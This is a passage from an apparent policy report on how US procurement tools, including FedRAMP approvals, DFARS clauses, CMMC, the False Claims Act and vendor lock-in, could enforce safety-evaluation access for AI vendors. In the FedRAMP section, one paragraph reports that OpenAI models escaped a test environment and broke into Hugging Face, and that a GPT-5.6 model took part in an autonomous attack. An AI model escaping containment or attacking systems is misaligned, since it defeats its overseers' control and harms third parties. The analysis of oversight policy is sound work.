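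In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) removed the 12-month limit on pilot approvals, but vendors must show progress towards the full rules at quarterly meetings or lose their approval.

Faster approval is very valuable to a company that wants to sell to the whole government. FedRAMP asked for security and evidence of demand in return, and it could also have asked for evaluation access. It has largely missed that chance with OpenAI and Google, although both still have to move from pilot approval to the full rules.

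### What the approval covers

FedRAMP checks whether a service protects the data that agencies put into it. Its assessors look at areas such as encryption, access and how quickly the vendor repairs flaws. They do not test for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour. In a draft of the 2024 priority scheme, FedRAMP stated that it did not certify the nature or quality of what a service does. It has since withdrawn that scheme, but neither the current security indicators nor the published reasons for giving ChatGPT priority include tests for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour.

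Security controls offer the public some protection. For example, they may make a model's weights harder to steal if the weights are inside the service that FedRAMP assessed. A developer's research computers and unreleased models will usually be outside that service.

The limits of this became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, cited the attack as a reason for vendors to prepare for attacks at AI speed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). He said companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies. Under the rules due in December, vendors are likewise to assume that a flaw can be exploited automatically unless they have evidence that it can't.

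These measures should help other cloud services withstand an attack by a model, but they do not test whether a model is likely to attempt one. By 4 August, agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already approved. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier.

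### How often FedRAMP withdraws approval

The clearest recent evidence on revocation comes from FedRAMP's tests of whether vendors respond to its messages. In late 2025, its messages about an emergency directive systematically failed to reach vendors, because many had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. From January 2026, FedRAMP required every approved service to keep a working security contact, and it began testing these contacts each quarter. From May, it could penalize a service by removing it from the marketplace, and from July it could also bar the service from returning for three months.

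The July test was the first after the grace period ended, and FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services, or 99%, responded. Ten did not, even after FedRAMP sent five emails and appealed to their agency customers. FedRAMP named all ten and gave them until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan or lose their approval the next day. The ten included an awards-management tool and a security robot, but also products from Accenture and CGI that would be harder for an agency to drop.

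The test was an easy case for the renewal inequality. Answering an email takes a vendor almost no effort, and FedRAMP would almost certainly notice a missing reply. A vendor that ignored the message risked losing all its federal business for that service. The result shows that vendors respond to a clear duty backed by a believable penalty, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a duty that cost them millions of dollars.

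None of the 20 notices in the FedRAMP public index from February to 1 December 2026 is about revoking a service for weak security, so the threat of revocation behind the rules due in December is still largely untested. If several widely used services miss the March 2027 deadline, FedRAMP will have to decide whether to revoke them.

Around 2020, according to ProPublica, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies' reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor. FedRAMP had approved many of these services even though details were missing. It then began to examine new applications more closely, and Microsoft's GCC High was one of the first to arrive after that change.

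### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data, with email, Teams and many other services. In early 2020 the Justice Department completed its own review, approved the product and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the application for its security approval that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where it encrypted and decrypted the data. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

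According to one former reviewer, the two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

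In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers stole email from senior officials through GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had approved. After a call with the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had its support to stand firm. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions on GCC High, his staff still did not have the diagrams. He ended the review that October, and Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted approval.

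Microsoft then asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting in December 2023, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, and criticised FedRAMP's work. Rogers had approved GCC High for the department, so if FedRAMP refused it, she would have been answerable for any breach. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High and that she stands by the evaluation behind them.

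Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed flaws. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" and noted that refusing approval would affect the agencies already using the product. On 26 December 2024 FedRAMP approved GCC High, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

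Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the approval. It said it never received the team's critical findings. Bergin blamed the long dispute on FedRAMP, which he said had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said FedRAMP had since strengthened its oversight. The Justice Department declined to comment.

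ProPublica based its account on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some anonymous. A reviewer's lack of confidence does not prove that a product is insecure, but the approval did not give the Justice Department the visibility it needed. In 2025 the department learned from ProPublica's reporting, not from FedRAMP or Microsoft, that engineers in China were helping to maintain its systems. Microsoft says it had told department officials about foreign engineers before 2020. The company has since ended the practice.

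### Whether early use removed the power to refuse

FedRAMP still had the formal power to refuse, as Conrad showed in 2023. By then, however, the Justice Department had depended on GCC High for more than three years. Other agencies had also adopted it, as had defence contractors, whose cloud services had to meet FedRAMP's standards. A refusal in December 2024 would have disrupted far more people than one in April 2020.

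Officials could easily describe the cost of switching, but nobody could estimate the loss from keeping the vendor. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team could not "even quantify the unknowns". The missing diagrams, whatever the reason for them, made it harder to show that GCC High was dangerous enough to justify the disruption. This is backwards for a buyer, because a vendor that cannot provide evidence should be in a weaker position than one that can.

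A fixed deadline would have helped. If Microsoft had known in 2020 that it would lose its place on the marketplace unless it produced the diagrams within six months, it would have had a strong reason to draw them or agree on another form of evidence. FedRAMP could also have limited use of the product to the Justice Department until it reached a decision. Agencies would have waited longer for the product, which is a real drawback when the alternative is an old government data centre.

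AI products may face a similar problem. According to Will, FedRAMP says that services with pilot approvals already have "wide-scale usage across government". ChatGPT and Gemini for Government both have pilot approvals. If either doesn't meet the full rules in 2027, the agencies using it will probably argue for more time, as the Justice Department did for Microsoft.

### Adding evaluation access to the cycle

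FedRAMP's existing routine has a natural place for each part of an evaluation-access duty.

| Existing step | What the vendor does now | What the duty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Submits security evidence | Lists the models behind the service and gives government testers accounts |
| Significant change | Gives notice | Provides a new model to testers 30 days before agencies use it |
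| Quarterly report | Reports on security | Reports weakened safeguards and failed safety tests |
| Annual assessment | Pays a firm to check its controls | Admits evaluators whom the government chooses |
| Emergency message | Completes required actions by a deadline | Answers questions about a newly found danger |

A vendor that wanted to give agencies a new model on 1 June would have to open it to government testers by 2 May. If the testers found on 20 May that the model readily helped with cyberattacks, agencies could stay on the old version while the vendor worked on a corrective action plan. A vendor that refused access would appear on the marketplace as "In Remediation", and after three months it would lose its approval.

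The first version of the duty should probably require vendors only to give testers access, not to reach a passing score. FedRAMP can check whether a tester received a working account by 2 May about as easily as it can check whether a vendor answered an email. A limit on how much help with a cyberattack is acceptable would be far harder to defend against objections from a vendor's lawyers and its agency customers. The test results could still go to every agency.

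FedRAMP would need a broader mandate. It now assesses the security of cloud services, and a vendor could object that a model's behaviour with other customers has nothing to do with federal data. The White House might be able to broaden the mandate by memo, but a statute would be safer. The 2024 draft is a modest precedent because it allowed FedRAMP to ask for extra information about an emerging technology, including performance metrics and policies on responsible use. FedRAMP would also have to restore a waiting period for new models, because its current rules generally let vendors make changes after giving notice.

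The duty would have to reach developers who do not run the service. Since November 2026, marketplace pages have listed the outside resources that each service depends on. FedRAMP could use these lists to identify the developer behind an office assistant and make the assistant's approval depend on that developer's cooperation. A developer would find it harder to refuse a condition that applied to every federal customer than a request from one reseller. Like GSA's clause, the duty would still cover only models that agencies use and could not delay a public release.

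The assessors would need a different source of income. If vendors paid a fee to GSA and GSA chose the assessors, no assessor would have to please the company it was testing. FedRAMP has few resources even for its current work. ProPublica reported a staff of roughly two dozen and an annual budget of $10 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 662 services in the July test. A serious evaluation of one frontier model would probably cost many times that.

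## Defence cybersecurity clauses: from self-reporting to a condition on renewal

FedRAMP covers cloud services, but much of the US military's sensitive data is stored on the computers of companies that make its parts, write its software and do its research. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has tried for more than a decade to make those companies protect that data. At first it relied on a contract clause and contractors' own reports of their compliance. In November 2025 it began to make renewal depend on a cybersecurity status that contracting officers must look up before they exercise an option. In July 2026, four months before outside assessments were due to become routine, it suspended them. Those assessments would have made the status reliable.

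### What DFARS 252.204-7012 requires

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) contains the Department of War's additions to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its clause 252.204-7012 dates from 2013. The current text, in a July 2026 class deviation from the department, protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive material such as engineering drawings with a military use.

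A contractor that keeps such information on its own systems must meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most are concrete, such as requiring a second proof of identity besides a password or locking accounts after repeated failed logins.

If the contractor discovers a cyber incident affecting one of these systems, it must find out which computers, data and accounts the attacker reached, and report to the department within 72 hours. It must keep copies of the affected systems and its records of network traffic for at least 90 days while the department decides whether it wants them. On request, it must also give the department access to any further information or equipment needed for forensic analysis.

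Subcontractors report directly to the department, then give the report's number to the company that hired them. An AI developer behind a reseller could report the same way, so the agency would not have to wait for the reseller to pass on the report.

The rules are also meant to make reporting safe for the contractor. A reported incident is not by itself evidence of poor security, and the contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the contractor complied. This lowers *a* in the earlier reporting inequality, where *a* is the chance that a vendor loses its renewal because of an honest report. The department may share information from a report with organisations whose work the incident could affect, but it must protect the contractor's identity and trade secrets as far as possible. GSA's March draft for AI would have made it much harder to warn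 other organisations in this way.

The clause does not apply to purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf items, and a vendor might argue that an unmodified chatbot subscription is such an item. The clause also covers only systems that hold defence information or support certain critical operations, so, like a FedRAMP approval, it will usually not cover a developer's research computers.

The definition of an incident includes any action through a computer network that compromises an information system or could harm it, and it does not require a human attacker. If a contractor's own AI agent broke into a system holding defence data, the contractor would have to report it.

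### Why the contractors' word was not enough

Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet the NIST requirements. A company in effect promised to meet them by submitting an offer, and the department rarely checked. In early 2018, according to the Washington Post, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of material, including plans for a submarine-launched missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network.

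The department's inspector general visited a sample of contractors and reported in July 2019 that they did not consistently follow the requirements. Some had not set up multifactor authentication or enforced strong passwords, and some had not fixed known vulnerabilities. The contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors complied. In 2023 the inspector general reviewed five audits completed since 2018 and found that all five had identified the same gap in oversight.

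From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves and post the result in a department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, down to a minimum of −203. A score is easier to check than a general promise, but the department still depended on the company to calculate it honestly.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, posted a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. The company did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Until then, an official who checked the database before exercising a contract option would have seen an almost perfect score.

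Contractors may also overestimate their compliance. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two industry surveys from August 2026 in which contractors had become more confident of their compliance but less able to prove it. The companies behind the surveys sell compliance products, so they have an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with the inspector general's.

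### The levels and the option gate

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it first announced in early 2020. CMMC has three levels. It adds few new security requirements and mostly checks whether contractors meet the ones they have already accepted.

| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Assessor | Assessment lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
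| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor | 1 year |
| 2 (self) | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor | 3 years |
| 2 (outside) | The same, usually in more sensitive work | The same 110 | An accredited private firm | 3 years |
| 3 | Information on the highest-priority programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | The government | 3 years |

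At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. The status is no longer current if the affirmation is more than a year old, or if the company's compliance has changed since the assessment.

Under the Department of War rules, a contracting officer must not award a contract that requires a CMMC level to a company without a current status at that level or higher. The officer must check the company's status in the database again before exercising an option or extending the contract. As with the telecom ban, the officer has no discretion, so *q* is close to 1 whenever the database shows no valid status.

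A company that meets most but not all of the Level 2 requirements can get a conditional status for 180 days while it fixes the rest. Suppose a contractor receives this status on 1 March 2027 and its option is due on 30 September. The status expires on 28 August. If the contractor has not closed the gaps by then, the contracting officer cannot exercise the option, however good its other work has been. The contractor knows both dates in March and can plan its spending around them.

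The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026). Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have started a year later and made outside assessment the normal requirement for Level 2. By 10 November 2028, CMMC was to apply to every contract that involves the protected information, except those solely for off-the-shelf items.

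### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that it says were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there were too few assessors to finish the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

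Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number of outside assessors at around 100 and reported experts' view that the department needed thousands. The department had estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 certificate. Because certificates last three years, each of the 100 assessors would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. Quality was also a concern, because the inspector general had found in January 2025 that the department did not adequately check how assessors were authorised.

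The argument about cost is less clear. The Small Business Administration estimated that third-party certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). Davies put the cost of the later phases at more than $7 billion a year for small and medium-sized businesses, DefenseScoop reported. But the department's 2024 estimate for a small company was about $105,000 per three-year cycle. That estimate excluded the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors already had to meet them.

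Industry comments suggest that much of the expense comes from those requirements. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal department summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and doubt about which information they had to protect, and some complained about assessors' fees. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* gives companies' difficulty in meeting existing standards as one probable reason for the halt. If so, the prospect of outside assessments revealed how many contractors were not doing what they had promised, and the department responded by postponing the assessments.

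*CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), by Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. Davies, by contrast, would prefer continuous checks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) quotes her as saying in September that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment captures one moment and threats keep changing. That is a fair criticism of a three-year certificate, but self-assessment has the same weakness and also lacks an independent assessor to catch mistakes.

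#### What contracts can still require

During the suspension, contracts may require only a Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). A contractor that has let its self-assessment lapse can still lose an option year. DFARS 252.204-7012 remains in force, and the department will carry out "select" assessments of its own, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026).

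For those government assessments, another DFARS clause, 252.240-7997, requires a contractor to give assessors access to its facilities, systems and staff. The contractor has 14 business days to dispute the findings, and the score then goes into the database for other defence buyers to see. GSA's AI clause contains nothing like this. But the government cannot inspect tens of thousands of companies this thoroughly, and a contractor that doesn't expect an inspection has much less reason to spend on security.

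For contracts that already require an outside assessment, officers must remove the requirement before exercising the next option, or at the next routine modification. The department is using the option date to remove a duty, which is much easier than adding one because a contractor has every reason to sign a change that saves it money.

The suspension also deprived contractors that had paid for an outside certificate in 2025 of most of the advantage they had expected over competitors that waited. The department had already redesigned CMMC in 2021 and moved its start date several times, so contractors will reasonably doubt that it will keep to the next deadline. This doubt lowers *q*, as a high switching cost does.

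In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes. Hive Systems lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other security frameworks and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had approved none of these by the end of October.

### How a false statement becomes a debt

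Contractors that overstate their security still face liability under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to deal with fraud by army suppliers. A company is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot escape liability by avoiding checks on whether its statements are true. A liable company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

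A statement is material if it would naturally tend to influence the decision to pay. Contractors have argued that their statements about cybersecurity fail this test because the department kept buying from companies it knew were not fully compliant. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne made that argument after a former cybersecurity manager, Brian Markus, sued it. In 2019 a federal court in California let the main claims proceed because Aerojet had disclosed some of its shortcomings but perhaps not all of them. In 2022 the court left materiality for a jury to decide. Aerojet settled for $9 million during the trial.

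The rule that an officer may not extend a contract without a valid status should make materiality easier to prove, because a false score then plainly affects whether the company gets paid. The rule is stronger evidence than the label M-26-04 recommends for AI contracts, because officials have to follow the rule. A contractor could now cite the suspension as a sign that the department cares little about outside assessment, but that would not excuse a false self-assessment. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the suspension may even increase the risk of liability, because the department now relies on contractors' own statements.

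Markus received $2.61 million of the Aerojet settlement. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, normally 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. This makes employees a check on the vendor that the buyer does not have to arrange, since an engineer may know that a security plan does not exist long before an inspector asks for it.

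#### Settlements in 2025

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the Justice Department reached nine cybersecurity settlements totalling about $52 million. The table shows four of them and one from December 2025. All five settlements resolved allegations and do not establish liability.

| Contractor | Amount | What the government alleged | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Used a development system without the required controls or a security plan on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts | $1.5 million |
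| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Left a false score in the database and used an email host that did not meet the required standard | $851,000 |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant | $1.75 million | Lacked required controls and gave a software company in Egypt access to sensitive files | None; the companies reported themselves |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Ran a laboratory without antivirus software and posted a score for a system that did not really exist | $201,250 |
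| Swiss Automation | $421,000 | Failed to protect drawings of parts it made for larger defence contractors | $65,000 |

In these cases, the government needed only to allege that the contractor had taken payment while failing to provide the security it had promised. It did not have to show that anyone had stolen data. Health Net Federal Services, which ran a health programme for military families, paid $11.3 million in February 2025 over similar allegations, including that it had ignored warnings from its own auditors.

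Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle government allegations that it had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software and falsely claimed that the software met security standards. This case is closer to AI than the others because it concerned the safety of a commercial product rather than the contractor's handling of government files.

The Act can also reach a company that has no contract with the government, because it covers anyone who causes a false claim. Swiss Automation, for example, supplied other contractors. An AI developer could be liable in the same way if it gave a reseller a false attestation about its testing, knowing the reseller would use it to get paid by an agency. A cure notice or a poor rating would normally apply only to the reseller.

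The liability does not depend on the buyer leaving, so it still deters breaches when the threat of non-renewal is weak. In the earlier example, the duty costs the vendor $4 million, $40 million of profit depends on renewal, and there is an even chance of discovery. If the agency is so dependent on the vendor that *q* is only 0.05, a breach costs the vendor an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × $40 million, or $1 million. A one-in-ten chance of owing triple damages on a $12 million loss adds $3.6 million, bringing the average cost of a breach to $4.6 million, which is more than the $4 million cost of complying.

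In some ways, the example makes the Act look stronger than it is. Settlements are usually closer to double damages than triple, and a contractor can argue that the government lost little if the product worked. Cases are also slow. The Raytheon settlement came four years after the conduct ended in 2021. And the Act punishes only false statements, so it doesn't penalize a vendor that openly refuses an audit.

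### The AI security framework

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to design a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework covers model weights, training data and source code, and risks such as theft, tampering and disloyal staff. It must extend existing frameworks, including CMMC, and the department may change the DFARS to make contractors follow it. It could apply to companies that develop, host or deploy AI for the department.

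The new framework could cover a frontier model's weights, which DFARS 252.204-7012 would not normally cover because they are the developer's commercial property and not defence information. Securing the weights would protect the public as well as the buyer, because anyone who stole them could use the model without the developer's safeguards. Like FedRAMP, however, the framework is about security and would not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

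Section 1533 comes closer to that by requiring a team to oversee the assessment of AI models across the department, with a common assessment framework due by June 2027 and assessments of the major systems by January 2028. These duties fall on the department, and a vendor has to help only if its contract provides for evaluation access. Officials negotiating options in 2027 would therefore do well to ask for that access before the assessors need it.

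The Department of War had to report to Congress on the security framework by 16 June 2026. The rules on safeguarding information that it reissued in July still had sections on defence information, CMMC, classified material and computer systems, but none on AI models. The same revision implemented the CMMC suspension. If the AI framework is built on CMMC as it now stands, developers would mostly assess themselves, much as defence contractors did with their networks before 2020.

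### What carries over to AI safety

The reporting rules need the least change. An AI incident clause could keep the 72-hour deadline, the central reporting office and the protection for contractors that report. The duty to preserve evidence would be especially useful, because a developer may replace a model within weeks of an incident, leaving testers nothing to examine.

> *Illustrative clause:* "After an AI incident, the Contractor shall preserve the model version, instructions and logs involved for at least 90 days, and shall give the Government access to them on request."

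The compliance check before a contract option is exercised would also work for AI developers. One record in a shared database could show whether a developer had given its auditors access and filed its reports, and every contracting officer buying that developer's model, directly or through a reseller, could check it. A yearly affirmation by a named executive would add liability under the False Claims Act if it stated facts. A court could find "We completed the agreed tests before each release" false, but it would struggle to judge "Our model is safe" because that is closer to an opinion.

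The number of outside assessments should be easier to manage for frontier AI than it was for CMMC. There are so few frontier developers that the government would need perhaps a dozen assessments a year rather than 25,000. A bill of $593,800 can ruin a small machine shop, but it is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The objection about cost, which did most to stop Phase 2, would therefore have little force if the duty applied only to the largest developers. However, few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them work for the companies they would be assessing.

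AI safety has no agreed equivalent of the defence control list. NIST publishes an assessment procedure for each of its 110 security requirements, and two competent assessors who check whether an account locks after failed logins should reach the same answer. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, describes good practice in general terms and sets no pass mark. Tests for dangerous capabilities exist, but developers and evaluators still disagree about which ones to run and what result should stop a release. If renewal depended on a disputed score, every refusal would invite a legal challenge.

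Even with an agreed list, CMMC left room for argument about what it covered. According to DefenseScoop, contractors complained that the department marked sensitive information inconsistently, so they could not always tell which systems needed protection. The parties to an AI clause would similarly have to settle whether a status earned by one version of a model covers a lightly modified successor, or an agent that combines the model with new tools.

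A three-year status would be far too long for a product that changes every few months. The CMMC rule that a status lapses when compliance changes suggests a better design. The developer's security status would last a year, but the evaluation of a model would expire when the vendor replaces that model. The contracting officer would check for both before exercising an option. Evaluators would have to work more often, and agencies would probably face some delay before they could use each new model.

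CMMC also had an advantage that a similar renewal condition for AI vendors would lack. Most defence suppliers can be replaced individually, so refusing to renew one contract rarely stops a programme. The department still backed away when it feared losing many suppliers at once. With frontier AI, it might fear losing even one company.

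## How dependence on a vendor weakens the renewal threat

A buyer's threat to drop a vendor is credible only while the buyer could bear to carry it out. In the earlier inequality, this means L, the buyer's loss from keeping a non-compliant vendor, must exceed S, its cost of switching. The vendor can raise S by making its product harder to remove. The buyer can lower S by preparing to leave, but it has to pay for those preparations long before the option date. US agencies have faced this problem with computer suppliers since the 1960s, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) faced it again in November 2026.

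### How an agency becomes dependent

Agencies usually come to depend on one supplier without deciding to. An office buys an email system, stores ten years of records in its format, and finds that a rival's product can read most of them but loses the links between them. Its programmers connect the system to payroll and case files, so switching would mean rewriting and testing each connection. Staff learn where everything is. The specialists who run the system know it better than any competing product, and they often help write the requirements for the next purchase.

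A replacement also needs security approval. Bundled licences are another obstacle, because an agency that drops only the security tools from a subscription that also covers email and storage may save nothing.

Licence terms can raise the cost of moving to another provider even when the software would run well there. In a 2024 report on cloud computing, GAO found that officials at five of the six agencies it examined had encountered restrictive licensing practices. These practices raised the agencies' costs or limited their choice of cloud provider, for example by requiring an agency to repurchase licences it already held in order to use them in the cloud.

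An agency that is not ready to leave when a contract ends often signs a bridge contract. GAO looked closely at 29 of these in 2015 and found that six had lasted more than three years. The Army planned one bridge, for computer support, to last 12 months, but it signed further bridges and the arrangement ran for 42. A vendor that has seen this happen will not worry much about an approaching expiry date.

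### What Greenstein measured in federal mainframes

The best measurements of an incumbent's advantage in federal computing come from mainframes, the large shared computers agencies used for records and payments. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, reconstructed agencies' purchases from 1972 to 1983 by comparing successive government inventories. Among offices that had used only one vendor, 84% of Honeywell's customers chose Honeywell again, compared with 73% for Univac, 60% for Burroughs, 56% for IBM and 46% for Control Data. IBM's result was puzzling because about 90% of its private-sector customers stayed.

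Repeat purchases do not prove dependence, since an office may simply like its supplier. Greenstein therefore estimated how much incumbency itself mattered, using 559 purchases in the narrowest sample and 613 in the widest. The method, a multinomial logit, gives each vendor a score u and converts the scores into probabilities:

chance of choosing vendor j = exp(u_j) ÷ the sum of exp(u) over all the vendors.

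The score accounted for factors such as the size of the new system, the type of work and the agency buying it. In the narrowest sample, any vendor except IBM scored 2.84 higher if it had already supplied the office with a system. Five equally attractive vendors would each win 20% of the time. Adding 2.84 to one vendor's score for being the incumbent would multiply its odds against each rival by about 17 and raise its chance of winning to 81%.

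IBM's advantage as the incumbent depended on which machine the office had. In offices with an IBM 360 or 370, which they could replace with a newer, compatible IBM system, incumbency added about 1.9 to IBM's score, enough for a 62% chance of being chosen in the same five-vendor example. IBM had no measurable advantage in offices with only older IBM machines, such as the 1400 series. Those offices faced a difficult conversion even if they stayed with IBM, so they had less reason to stay.

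Once Greenstein allowed for this, the amount an office had invested with its vendor made little reliable difference. We would expect that result if most of the cost of switching comes from one-off work, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. In the earlier example, the invented agency's switching cost grew by $10 million a year. If mainframes are a guide, much of that cost may instead come with the first deployment, before the first option date.

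Greenstein could not fully separate switching costs from an unmeasured preference for the incumbent or from GSA's supervision of large purchases. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) found contrary evidence outside government when they studied how computer users, including more than half of the large-scale users in the United States, moved from mainframes to networks of smaller machines. They rejected vendor lock-in as an explanation for slow moves and emphasised "co-invention", the work customers must do, whatever their contract terms, to fit a new technology to their own needs.

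Buyers choose some of their dependence on a vendor. Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, identified operating systems and application software as the main sources of switching costs. Buyers who looked ahead knew that everyday decisions about programming and maintenance would affect how easily they could switch vendors, and some changed their practices accordingly.

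#### When a buyer gains by ignoring the cost of switching

In the 1970s, GSA was widely thought to give little weight to conversion costs when it compared bids. Agencies complained that this made them switch unnecessarily. After GAO showed that the costs could be large, GSA began estimating them and typically added the estimate to the bid of any vendor whose machines were incompatible with the old ones.

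*Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) argued that the old policy of ignoring switching costs had some merit. Suppose the incumbent can supply a system for $1 million, a rival can supply an equally good one for $1.1 million, and changing vendors would cost the agency $500,000. If the agency counts the switching cost, the incumbent can charge almost $1.6 million. If GSA promises to ignore it, the incumbent has to bid just under $1.1 million. The agency then saves about $500,000 without changing vendors.

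The promise to ignore switching costs backfires if the incumbent is the more expensive producer. If the two vendors' costs were swapped, the agency would move to the cheaper rival, paying about $1.1 million for the system and $500,000 to switch. Had GSA counted the switching cost, the incumbent would have kept the work for just under $1.5 million. Ignoring switching costs is therefore better when most agencies already use the supplier with the lower costs. In intermediate cases, the government may do best to count only part of them. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's numerical examples, the best share to count was 21.5%.

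The model is about price, but it also applies to safety duties. The telecom ban, for instance, stops officials from weighing the cost of replacing a supplier. If a similar rule made renewal depend on an audit, an incumbent that could afford the audit would accept it, and its customers would not have to switch. If the incumbent refused, every agency would bear its full switching cost. The promise to drop a vendor that refuses must also come from someone other than the agency paying for the switch, which would be tempted to break it.

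### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In late 2020, the government discovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies. Many agencies used Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked security features that might have alerted them. Those features came with the G5 licence, whose retail price was nearly 60% higher. Agencies had resisted the upgrade for years, partly because they already bought similar tools from other companies.

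Microsoft first offered a free one-year trial of an auditing tool, but fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. In August 2021, at a White House cybersecurity summit, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. The administration wanted Microsoft's advanced security tools included in agencies' existing licences. According to ProPublica, Microsoft would not give them away permanently, so it offered them free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

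The plan depended on the consultants, who worked inside the agencies, got the tools running and trained the staff. Salespeople also advised agencies to cancel competing products, which they called redundant. Eight former employees described the plan to ProPublica, most of them anonymously. One said of the paid renewals, "It was explicit that this was the end game." Former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023.

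A hypothetical example shows why few agencies would go back. An agency used to pay $100 a year per worker to Microsoft and $40 to other companies for security tools. At the end of the free year, it can pay $160 a year for G5, or return to the old arrangement for $140 a year plus a one-off $30 for reinstallation and retraining. Staying with G5 costs $10 less in the first year but $30 more over three years ($480 rather than $450). An agency with an annual budget will tend to compare the first-year costs.

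Microsoft disputes that it trapped anyone. Steve Faehl, who led security for its federal business, said its only aim was to answer an urgent government request, that nothing guaranteed agencies would buy the licences, and that they could use other vendors. He said customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had followed procurement law and tested several vendors' products. These explanations don't rule out dependence, because an agency can be satisfied with a product and also find it expensive to leave.

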